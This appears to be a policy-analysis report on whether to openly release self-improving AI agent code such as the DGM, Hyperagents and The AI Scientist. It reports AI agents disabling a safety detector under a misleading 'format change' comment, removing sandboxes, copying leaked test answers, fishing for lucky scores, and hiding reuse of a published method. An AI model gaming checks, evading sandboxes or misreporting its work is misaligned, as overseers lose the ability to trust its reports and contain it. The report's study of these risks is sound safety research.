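The team warns users that the repository runs untrusted code written by a model. The team considers overtly malicious actions "highly unlikely" with its own settings and models, but adds that the code may still be destructive because a model is not capable or aligned enough. Anyone who uses the repository accepts these risks.

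The warning describes the hazard fairly and rightly covers damage through incompetence. But the reassurance applies only to the team's settings and models, so someone who uses a newer model has no estimate of the risk. In the paper's ethics statement, the team "explicitly discourage" running the agents without a sandbox. The README omits this advice, which would have taken one more sentence in the warning, and many people who download code never read the ethics statement.

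A user can accept a risk to their own machine, but not on behalf of a colleague whose files are on the same server.

### The AI Scientist and Hyperagents

The README for *The AI Scientist* warns more specifically of dangerous software packages, web access and runaway processes, some of which had caused trouble in the team's own runs. Users run the system at their own discretion, and the team asks them to put it in a container and restrict its web access.

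The standard installation runs model-written code directly on the user's machine. An outside contributor supplied a Docker image, which is in a folder called "experimental". Its example command passes the user's OpenAI key into the container, lets the code inside change a folder on the host, and sets no limit on memory or network access. Users who follow the instructions still have to set up much of the isolation themselves.

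Records of the code's licence are inconsistent. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues state that both versions of the system are under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code. An index of open-source projects listed *The AI Scientist* under Apache 2.0 in December 2024. But *AI Scientist-v2*, a blog post about the second version, describes a custom licence that requires users to disclose AI authorship when they publish the system's output. Star History's *SakanaAI/AI-Scientist*, a page that tracks the first version's popularity, showed no recognised standard licence in April 2026. The team may have changed the terms. If so, people who obtained the code under Apache 2.0 keep their rights to that copy, because the licence is irrevocable.

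The HyperAgents repository repeats the DGM repository's warning word for word. The team also released logs of all prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures so that others can audit the experiments. According to the HyperAgents documentation, the licence forbids commercial use, which may deter some companies but won't deter careless hobbyists. Neither this licence nor Apache 2.0 requires anyone to use a sandbox.

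### Which safeguards travel with the code

Published code comes with a container definition, a time limit on each run, a cautious prompt and a warning, all as defaults that a new user can edit. Safeguards that depended on the laboratory's people and accounts are not included. The DGM team monitored scores and code changes, but nobody has to do that for a copy. A spending limit belongs to the account that pays for the model, so each user has to set a new one or run without one.

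Publishing the code also does not fix the choice of model. Users of The AI Scientist can add a model by editing one file, and the README advises only against models much weaker than GPT-4, without setting an upper limit on capability.

The model's provider can still watch for abuse and close an account, unless the user runs a downloadable model on their own hardware.

An unofficial version of Hyperagents shows how quickly safety defaults can change. Outside programmers rewrote the system in another programming language, keeping its self-improvement loop, and describe it in HyperAgents' *Introduction* as inspired by Meta's research. The original team ran agent-written code in restricted containers, but HyperAgents' *Quick start*, the guide to the rewritten version, marks the container software Docker as "optional". The guide also suggests several models, including one that users can run locally.

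Researchers cannot withdraw code once others have copied it. By the end of April 2026, GitHub users had made about 1,900 public copies of The AI Scientist's repository, according to Star History, up from 1,167 in December 2024. Deleting the original would not remove those copies or any private ones. The number of public copies is a poor guide to how many people run the system, since some copies are unused and plain downloads aren't counted.

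Corrections have the same difficulty. If the developers fix a fault, new users get the fix, but an existing copy keeps the fault until its owner updates it. Research code may also get little maintenance. For example, the DGM repository's history has five sets of changes.

### What openness has delivered so far

Supporters of open release expect it to let others replicate results, catch errors, take part in the research and study its safety. There is now some evidence on each of these.

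Exact replication has turned out to be the weakest benefit of publishing the code. A DGM run is slow and expensive, and it depends on a company continuing to offer the same model. Roesner and Kohno (2026), two security researchers who reused the DGM's code, mention in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the agents' modifications, is now deprecated. The published logs last longer, so readers can still check what the agents did even if they can't reproduce it.

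Scrutiny has worked better. The critics who questioned whether The AI Scientist had rewritten its own controls needed the code to do so. The blogger lovkush made a similar check on the second version, which Sakana AI had said no longer relied on code templates written by people. *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* points out that the step that generates ideas still requires human-written code as input, though it concedes that this code is now generic, whereas the first version started from a complete experiment. Such corrections have some bearing on safety, because estimating the risk from an autonomous system requires knowing how autonomous it is.

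Access has also widened. The README for *The AI Scientist* gives a usual cost of less than $15 per paper. People who run the code outside a container can get the same low price. Outsiders have contributed templates for infectious disease modelling, quantum chemistry and earthquake prediction.

In a passage quoted in lucavauda's *On the Security of AI Scientist*, the original team says it shared the paper and code primarily to show what was possible and what soon might be, so safety was not the main reason it gave for the release.

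### The study of contaminated benchmarks

The best evidence for independent safety research comes from a September 2026 study by Roesner and Kohno. Self-improving agents learn from the tasks used to score them, so they examined what happens if someone tampers with those tasks. Roesner and Kohno chose the DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a similar system from another group, partly because the code for all three was public.

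Researchers wrote programming tasks that an agent could pass only by leaving out a standard security check. Agents improved themselves on these tasks for several generations. Each resulting agent then made three attempts at each of ten ordinary tasks in which leaving out the check served no purpose.

Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, left out the check in all 30 solutions in both runs. SICA did the same with two models. Agents that evolved on a clean version of the tasks never left it out, so the contaminated tasks were the cause.

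The DGM did better in early trials, where no agent built the kind of tool that would have spread the fault. Its standard prompt tells agents to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. When Roesner and Kohno rewrote that prompt, one model produced unsafe code in all 30 solutions in both runs, while two others produced none. They believe the original prompt protected against the fault by accident, since it was written to prevent overfitting. Nobody downloading the DGM would have known that the prompt was also a safeguard, and a user could easily have changed it to get faster results.

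SICA's released code does include a safeguard, a committee of three AI reviewers that examines each proposed change, but the committee let the unsafe changes through. In the runs with one model, all three reviewers endorsed leaving out the check everywhere and objected only to the change's complexity and testing. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto security problems. It approved the first unsafe proposal and blocked the next.

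The contamination also persisted when the agents continued to evolve on clean tasks, where they still left out the check in at least 28 of 30 solutions. A general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a relevant task, barely helped. Tasks designed with knowledge of the contamination reduced the number of solutions without the check to eight for the modified DGM and zero for the other two, but only Hyperagents deleted the faulty instruction altogether.

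The experiments were small, with one or two runs per condition. Every task in the contaminated set pushed towards the same fault, and a diluted set might have less effect. The systems also ran on partly different models, so the study can't show how much of the DGM's resistance came from its design. It does establish that the problem can occur in published systems, which no one had shown before.

The work also turned up an ordinary bug. The containers in which Hyperagents attempted its programming tasks included the project's change history, which contained the hidden tests and reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found these and copied from them. The Hyperagents team confirmed the bug and the proposed fix, and the DGM had the same bug. The older models that produced the published scores may never have looked in the history. Searching the released logs for commands that read it could show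 whether they did.

This is a success for open release, but it came late. The version of the DGM used in the study dates from August 2025, so people had been able to run it for over a year. Attackers can also learn from the study what to try. Roesner and Kohno, as university security researchers, would probably have received the code if they had asked. Their work is therefore stronger evidence for giving independent researchers access than for giving it to everyone. The bloggers who examined The AI Scientist are better evidence for full release, because an author choosing who gets the code might well have left them out.

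### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh such effects. A publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse. Whether it makes the world safer depends on which group gains more.

How much an attacker gains from a publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from other attackers, and on whether they can understand the publication and use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the idea but not to invent it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A paper's insight mostly helps skilled groups, whereas finished code mostly helps less skilled ones, since experts could have rebuilt the code from the paper.

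Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, enough people then work on a remedy, and an effective remedy exists. The remedy must also reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare disclosure across several fields. Disclosing a software flaw is usually better than keeping it secret, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, but this flaw could not easily be fixed without replacing the lock system in each building. Publishing how to enrich uranium would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build defences such as bunkers.

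They think much of AI is more like the locks than the software. A faked voice on the telephone exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, and no update can remove that habit. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. The framework covers only security, so a paper that fails this test could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

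Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group assumed its rivals would publish, the argument would justify any release.

### Who defends against a self-improving agent?

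The answer differs between faults in the released agent and the effects of the method itself.

Faults in a scaffold behave much like other software flaws. The answer-key leak had a short fix, and the maintainers are the obvious people to make such fixes. The computer-security case for disclosure therefore applies to these faults almost unchanged, except for old copies that nobody updates. Contaminated agents are a harder case because the person running the agent has to defend it, may not know that anything is wrong, and has no general remedy.

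The framework also fits careless use fairly well. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest replacing "attackers" with people who use a technology negligently. The best defence may then be to improve the technology itself, which researchers can do before they publish. For The AI Scientist, that would have meant making the container the default, which would have taken little work and protected the users who ignore warnings.

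The framework fits least well when the concern is that AI development will outrun human oversight. Shevlane and Dafoe leave such structural risks out of their analysis, so applying it here is an extension. In place of the usual attacker, there is a company or research group trying to build better systems. The natural defenders would be safety teams, outside evaluators and governments. But many safety teams work for the companies that would use the method to speed up development, so the same paper reaches both the safety teams and the developers.

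There is also no agreed remedy for publication to spread. A working scaffold can be copied in seconds, while better oversight needs trained people, new procedures and perhaps new law. Publication can still raise the alarm, as the DGM team hoped, which helps people who are able to respond.

Supporters of openness reasonably reply that defenders need something to study, and that they had better start with weak systems than with strong ones. The contaminated-benchmark study fits this argument, as does the Tulane-led study of faults in archives, which used the DGM's own selection code. Both teams learned about self-improving agents while the agents were fairly harmless.

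On this evidence, releasing the DGM probably helped defenders deal with faults in the agents. It is much less clear that it helped them keep up with the pace of development, because that depends on whether overseers learn from such systems as fast as developers do.

### Alternatives to full release

Researchers can publish the ideas without the code, delay releasing the code, send it only to people who ask, or let evaluators test it first. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the full range of options, since each form of release helps different people.

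Publishing a paper without its code slows down people who could run the program but not write it. It also prevents most of the scrutiny described above. Nobody could have found the answer-key leak from the text of a paper. Companies already keep many coding agents private. These included the best performers on SWE-bench when the DGM paper appeared, so outsiders could compare their scores but not examine their scaffolds.

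Withholding the code probably protects less for a scaffold than for a trained model, because rebuilding a large model takes expensive computing, while a scaffold is a modest amount of ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues print pseudocode for their algorithm, and a current coding model could probably reconstruct much of the system from a paper that detailed. To withhold the method effectively, the team would also have had to cut detail from the paper.

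A well-known example of **delayed release** is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, then released them in stages over several months. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. They showed that skilled people could copy the model, but provided less evidence about whether less skilled people could. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by the most capable people who might misuse it.

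Delaying a code release is worthwhile only if someone uses the time. In computer security, the company responsible for a flawed product uses the delay to write a patch. One of the Brown students pointed out that this often takes about a month, much less than OpenAI's delay. A team releasing a self-improving agent could spend a few weeks fixing the default isolation and testing it with current models. The drawback is that other researchers have to wait, and a rival may publish first.

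**Access on request** lets authors see who receives the code. The team behind Grover, a model designed to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it, published the code and data in 2019. For some months, researchers had to email the team for the larger trained models, until the team released those too. Screening requests takes time, and small research groups have little to spare. It also favours people with a university address and lets authors deny their critics access. If a single recipient leaks the files, the screening no longer protects anything.

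**Early sharing with evaluators** follows the custom in computer security of warning the responsible company before the public. Anthropic has given METR access to unpublished evidence about its models, so the practice exists at the largest laboratories. Neither the DGM paper nor *Hyperagents* mentions such a step in its safety section. It would delay release by some weeks and take up evaluators' time, which is scarce. Evaluators who depend on a laboratory for access may also hesitate to criticise it in public.

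Of the four options, this one still seems to give a small team the most benefit for its effort, and the team can still release everything afterwards. Roesner and Kohno noticed the answer-key leak in preliminary runs, after putting Claude Sonnet 4.5 into Hyperagents. The original team had used that model for its other experiments but an older one for the programming tasks. An outside tester who tried the newer model on those tasks for a few days would probably have found the leak before anyone else had a copy of the code.

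## Whether publication speeds up self-improving AI

Documenting issues, sandboxing agents and testing them before release can reduce harm from faulty agents. These practices do not limit the harm that could follow if a method works well and other groups use it to develop AI faster than people can oversee it. The size of that risk depends on how much a publication speeds up development, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

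### The counterfactual effect of a paper

The counterfactual effect of a publication is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This effect may be small even when many groups use the published method, if they would soon have found something equally good.

For a single laboratory, a rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

time gained = u × d × g

Here u is the probability that the laboratory adopts the method because of the paper, d is how much longer it would otherwise have waited for an equally good method, and g is the fraction by which the method speeds up its research. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of adoption is one half, the wait would have been six months and the method makes research 5% faster. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 6 × 0.05 = 0.15 months, or between four and five days. Gaining a full year from one paper would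 take something like certain adoption, a wait of two years and research that runs 50% faster.

The formula treats g as fixed. If faster research led to still better methods, as in recursive self-improvement, the gain would grow over time and the formula would underestimate it. The formula also covers only the developers. Safety researchers read the same papers, so judging whether publication makes oversight harder requires the same three figures for them.

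### From STOP to the Infinity Machine

Each new published system removes a limit that its developers saw in earlier work. STOP improved a program that improves other programs, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the skill its scoring tasks measure is not always the skill that self-modification requires. In the DGM, they used coding for both, so that a better coding agent should also be better at editing agents. That solution does not extend to other subjects. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but does not become better at rewriting its own code as a result. Zhang and colleagues therefore let agents edit the improvement procedure as well.

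Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, addressed another limit of the DGM and its successor HGM, whose agents plan each edit from a single run, usually a recent failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent two of its own runs on different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake. It can also show the agent how a member of another lineage handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the failing one looks for what that agent did differently and writes its own version. These comparisons use existing logs, so they need no extra tests. By changing only the scaffold, the system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

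The Infinity Machine, which worked through fourteen problems in six days for about $180 in model usage, shows how cheap such work has become. It took its rule for choosing what to build on next from the DGM and from Hyra, another published system. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to

σ(10(s − s̄)) / (1 + c),

where s is its score, s̄ is the average of the three best scores, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A candidate that matches the average of the top three and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With three children the weight falls to 0.125, about the same as for an untried candidate that scores 0.2 lower.

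The project produced four results that beat published records in quantum information. However, Ganesan used the DGM's rule to choose among solutions to a problem, not among versions of the agent. The rule may have contributed little, since each problem received at most about fifteen proposals, and there was no run without the rule for comparison. Ganesan's own changes mattered more. After the system wasted runs on unsuitable search strategies, Ganesan replaced the list of strategies for mathematics by hand, and the next session produced one of the four records. The one change the system wrote for itself raised the score on one set of tasks only from 0.927 to 0.944 and failed the cost limit. Ganesan reports no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

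Some of these links are stronger evidence than others of publication's effect. *Hyperagents* has the same lead author as the DGM paper, and Jeff Clune worked on both, so that team would have had the DGM's ideas and code even without publication. The Mendel Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine are better evidence because they came from people who were not involved in the DGM and learned of it from published work. Even so, Ganesan took only one line of mathematics from the DGM, which would have been just as available in a paper published without code.

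There is also evidence that d, the wait for an equivalent method, was short. The DGM paper describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) as concurrent work, so other researchers would have had the basic idea at about the same time even if the DGM paper had not been published. They might not have had DGM's archive, which keeps weaker versions as starting points, because SICA has no such archive.

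### What carries over to other models and tasks

A published scaffold matters more if people can use it with models and tasks that its developers never tried. The DGM's evolved scaffold also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet added almost ten points with the evolved scaffold but made almost no difference with the original one. A group with a new model and a poor scaffold could therefore have gained a lot from the DGM's code without repeating the two-week search.

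Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the 30.7% solved by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent.

*Hyperagents* measures something closer to self-improvement, which is how good an agent is at producing better agents. The measure, called imp@k, starts with a meta agent M, which makes the changes, and a task agent A, which does the work. M stays frozen while it makes up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. Then

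imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of A.

The researchers choose the best agent on one set of tasks and score it on another, so a lucky result on the first set does not inflate the measure. In the mathematics-grading experiment, meta agents transferred from paper review and robotics raised the score from 0.0 to 0.630, an imp@50 of 0.630. Meta agents from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the same two subjects had an imp@50 of 0.0, so of the two systems, only the newer one produced meta agents that could improve agents in a new subject.

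This is the best published evidence that a system can get better at improving and use that ability elsewhere. The size of the effect is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agents scored zero for not giving their answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning that format. The features the transferred agents brought with them were also fairly ordinary, including a record of each version's scores and a file of notes on what had worked. Anyone who reads a description of these features could add them to a scaffold in an afternoon.

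The advantage faded in longer runs. The researchers unfroze the meta agents and let both kinds of run continue for 200 rounds. Runs that started with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. The transfer seems to have saved time at the start without raising the final level. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

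### Gains over what people already use

Most of these gains are relative to a deliberately simple starting agent. The counterfactual effect is the gain over whatever the user would otherwise have run. The table shows both kinds of comparison.

| System and test | Compared with | Comparison score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Its own first scaffold | 19.0% | 59.5% |
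| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Its own first scaffold | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| Hyperagents, mathematics grading | A starting agent with the wrong answer format | 0% | 63.0% |
| Hyperagents, mathematics grading, full benchmark | ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people designed | 56.1% | 60.1% |
| Ouroboros, SWE-bench Pro | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same model | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Ouroboros, GAIA | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same model | 78.8% | 78.2% |
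| Ouroboros, CL-Bench | Claude Code, with the same model | 0.186 | 0.230 |

Gains of 40 points or more appear only against weak starting agents, while differences from tools that people already use range from slightly negative to modest. Ouroboros, the agent that has been rewriting its own code in public, was about level with the commercial agents on SWE-bench Pro (long coding tasks) and GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches). It did better on CL-Bench, which tests whether an agent learns over a series of tasks. Razzhigaev and colleagues had switched off its self-editing for that test, and they attribute the result to the scaffold's memory. Because they released the scaffold under a permissive licence, a competitor could copy that memory design.

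Ouroboros also has the best reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 86.7% against 83.8% for Claude Code. But the two agents ran on different models, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

The DGM did reasonably well against existing coding agents in 2025. Its best agent matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On Polyglot it clearly beat Aider, which people had developed and tested on that benchmark for over a year, but it fell short of the best closed agents. A company with one of those agents had no reason to switch to the DGM's evolved code, though it could still have applied the search method to its own agent.

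### The model underneath

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's capabilities limit what the DGM can achieve. Later progress supports this. After 80 rounds of scaffold changes, the DGM reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, whereas Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026). That score also depends on a scaffold, but better models probably account for most of the difference.

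An experiment in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* suggests the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models the same 55 bug-fixing tasks and varied the feedback each model received on its earlier attempts. The stronger model, Sonnet, solved 85 to 89% of the tasks and the weaker one, Haiku, solved 44 to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

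The Mendel Gödel Machine is the main evidence that performance doesn't depend only on the model. With an evolved scaffold, its small Qwen model beat the reported Polyglot score of GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025. Liu and colleagues then moved the scaffold to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another downloadable model, and reached 96.9%, though this figure doesn't separate the scaffold's contribution from what the model could have scored with a simpler one. A published scaffold may therefore matter most to people who can't access the strongest models, because it lets them do more with a weaker one.

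Leading laboratories have both the strongest models and private tools for using them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an OpenAI model post-training another model from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training is the further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. OpenAI also says its researchers use the model throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. None of the published scaffold systems trains its own foundation model, so the laboratories are ahead of the literature on that point.

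This suggests, but does not prove, that u and g are small for such companies, because outsiders can't see whether a private system borrowed its archive or its selection rule from a paper. Methods also move from companies into published research. Zhang and two colleagues did the work on *Hyperagents* during internships at Meta, so Meta already had the method when it published the code and made it available to everyone else.

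### Do the gains level off?

If self-improvement soon runs out, a published method gives its users a single gain, after which they progress at the old rate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues set out when this should happen. Suppose that a quality score can't exceed 1, that the first draft scores V₀, and that round t of revision adds a gain ηₜ. The gains together can't exceed the room available:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

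On a benchmark that ends at 100%, an agent that starts at 20% can gain at most 80 percentage points, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, almost by definition. It can keep improving for longer if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing, for example because it writes a testing tool that lets it check repairs it could not check before. Under the paper's assumptions, a fixed model still limits how far the agent can improve, and only changing the model can raise that limit.

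Their measurements do show shrinking gains. Over three rounds of revision, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for Haiku. But tasks that an agent had already solved could add nothing in later rounds, and the unsolved ones were harder, so gains would shrink even without a ceiling. The team also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, in which the amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next. Human programmers followed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline may just be a general feature of editing.

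These agents were also revising their answers inside a fixed scaffold, whereas the DGM revises the scaffold itself. The DGM's control run is more relevant. Its editor stayed fixed, and its gains tapered off early. The experiment stopped at 80 rounds, so nobody knows when the full system would have levelled off.

The levelling off of gains is only partly reassuring about publication, because a newer model can raise the limit. The same public method can then produce another gain without further work by the people who first developed it. The paper cites an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process while running. This worked better than more fixed procedures with a strong model, but worse with a medium-strength one. If that holds generally, published methods of this kind will become more useful as models improve.

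### Training a better model

The evidence from the DGM, Hyperagents, the Mendel Gödel Machine and Ouroboros concerns scaffolds. Faster progress in AI as a whole also depends on better training methods, and AI fell well short of human researchers in the strongest recent test of developing them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test run by Epoch AI. The testers chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent an equally good method. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised AI processors and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real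 improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

A second part of the test used two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra achieved the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding the published method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the full text.

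This test comes closest to comparing a world with a paper to one without it. It suggests that reading the paper helped, but the newer models were also more capable in general, and the test can't separate the two causes. It also shows that publications can reach AI development without a human reader. A model can learn a method in training and apply it later without naming the source, which would make the paper's influence very hard to trace. However, the models still had trouble carrying out the method even when they knew it.

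Other tests suggest that AI does much better when the goal is a single number. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art, though, according to the title, it also gamed the specification. By contrast, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges in which they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. The Infinity Machine's one attempt at language model training had an intermediate result. It closed 24% of the gap between a small starting model and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but only after Ganesan had replaced its search strategies.

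OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train another model is consistent with Epoch AI's result, since applying known methods is easier than inventing a new one. But Epoch AI's result does not show that publishing scaffolds is harmless. The test used one set of agents at one point in time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. A better scaffold might improve a model's research on training, but none of these experiments tested an evolved scaffold on that research.

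### Size, direction and the missing measurements

Publication has almost certainly sped up work on self-improving agents outside the large companies. Liu and colleagues and Ganesan both built directly on published designs, and would otherwise have had to work out more for themselves. Any one paper so far has probably sped up work at the leading laboratories too, but only slightly. Their own agents were already better than the DGM's, at least one other group had the basic idea at the same time, and the main obstacles in training research lie elsewhere. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, and it applies less well to a series of papers, since each one makes the next easier.

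It is still unknown whether publication has helped developers more than the people who oversee them, and no study has compared how much time each side gained. Safety researchers used the DGM's code to study contaminated benchmarks and faults that persist in archives, which would have been harder without it.

Better estimates of u and d would reduce the uncertainty. To estimate u, laboratories could tell an outside evaluator such as METR which published methods their internal agents use. To estimate d, researchers could adapt Epoch AI's design by giving the earlier literature to a model whose training data ends before the DGM appeared, then measuring how often it independently proposes keeping an archive of agents. Frequent rediscovery would suggest that the idea was easy to find, though a model is only a rough substitute for a research community.

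Measuring the speed-up g requires a direct comparison. The same model could attempt Epoch AI's training task in a good commercial scaffold and in a published evolved one, with the same computing budget for each. Repeated runs would show whether the published scaffold helps the model with research on training more than the commercial one does.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have specified an experiment on whether gains level off, which someone could run now. The model stays fixed while the scaffold starts with no tools, then gains the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write and keep new tools. At each step, the researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent can solve in at least one of several attempts. If that share kept rising during a run only at the last step, published scaffolds that write tools would deserve more caution than the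 rest.

Researchers could also measure how much publication helps reviewers by planting faults in a set of agents and timing how quickly reviewers find them, with and without access to published code and logs from similar systems.

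## How safety measures become reasons to publish

Nobody can yet measure how much a publication speeds up AI development, so researchers have to rely on arguments when deciding whether to publish. The safety and ethics sections of papers on self-improving AI contain four arguments for publishing: current models are too weak to be dangerous, it is better to find problems early, the method could make AI safer, and the benefits outweigh the risks. A fifth, that someone else will do the work anyway, is more common in the wider debate than in the papers.

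Researchers rarely state these arguments as premises and a conclusion, so reconstructing them takes some interpretation. A reconstruction also has to specify which decision the argument supports, because a good reason to run an experiment may not be a good reason to publish the method or release the code.

### Current models are too weak to be dangerous

Zelikman and colleagues make this argument most carefully, in STOP's ethics statement. It runs roughly as follows.

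1. STOP rewrites a scaffold and leaves the language model alone, so it is not full recursive self-improvement.
2. Its scaffolds are no better than those that experts write by hand.
3. People who want to misuse AI can already use the experts' scaffolds.
4. STOP therefore does not currently make misuse easier.

The conclusion follows, and the word "currently" limits it properly, but the team states the comparison with expert scaffolds as a belief. The main experiments compare STOP's programs with its starting program and two simple alternatives. Some gains over the starting program were large, such as a rise from 21.2% to 75.1% on logic problems not used in the search. But the starting program is very simple, so the gap doesn't show how well an expert's scaffold would have done.

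STOP's results also show how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. With the newer GPT-4, the same code raised average performance over the first few rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues concede that the method's reach is hard to assess as models grow more powerful. They also note that developers could add retraining to the loop, which would undermine the claim that only the scaffold changes.

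In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues say their research was safe partly because the best models of the time were limited. This is plausible for a two-week run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they also expect that self-improving systems will "inevitably" become more capable, and people can run the released code with any later model. In their safety discussions, neither team names a model or a level of ability at which someone should reassess the risk. Without that, the argument justifies the experiments but not an open-ended release.

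### It is better to see problems early

Zelikman and colleagues write that they "would rather first observe problems with GPT-4 in simplified settings" than with stronger models in real use. This assumes that the problems will appear in stronger models anyway, that they are safer to study in weaker models, and that the lessons will carry over. They add that people may misjudge what future models can do if nobody tests them with strong scaffolds.

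This argument has the best evidence of the five. The STOP team measured how often GPT-4 removed a sandbox and found that a written warning didn't help. Outside researchers later used the DGM's code to study contaminated benchmarks and inherited faults.

The weak point is the assumption that lessons carry over. The evasions in STOP were easy to detect, so they were easy to study but did little to prepare researchers for subtle ones. Repeating STOP's measurement of how often they occur on each new model would make the early result much more useful as a warning, but the safety discussions in the DGM paper and *Hyperagents* report no comparable rate.

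The argument is also a stronger reason to study such systems than to release them. A team could publish its failure rates and examples widely while sharing the full method with fewer people, though this would reduce outside scrutiny.

### Self-improvement could make AI safer

The DGM improves whatever its designers choose to score. If researchers can write a test that captures a safety property, and agents raise their scores by improving that property, self-improvement could produce safer AI. Zhang and colleagues call this path "promising, albeit challenging" and support it with their preliminary experiment on hallucinated tool use.

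One agent reduced the problem without tampering with the test, while another got a perfect score by disabling the detector. In the published code change, the second agent replaced the detector's markers with a structured record of each tool call, and a comment described this as a change of format. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might easily have approved the change as tidying up. Zhang and colleagues relate the case to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

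*Hyperagents* describes a more encouraging case. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. At one point the system predicted acceptance for 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. It had written its own check for lopsided predictions, and after it used the check to correct the problem, its accuracy rose to 63%.

The two cases differ in how the fault affected the score. Lopsided predictions lowered it, so selection favoured a repair, whereas disabling the detector raised it. We can therefore expect self-improvement to remove faults that lower the score and keep those that raise it. A safety fault can do either, so whether it is removed depends on the test. In an appendix to *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues similarly write that safety will depend increasingly on how faithful and robust the evaluation is.

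### The benefits outweigh the risks

The DGM paper's ethics statement contains the most direct argument for going ahead. Zhang and colleagues believe the research benefits "outweigh the risks". The benefits they name are better methods for controlled, auditable self-improvement and a demonstration of practical safeguards. The risk they name is that people could use stronger coding agents to create harmful code. They don't estimate the size of the benefits or the risk, or discuss whether the people who benefit are also the people at risk.

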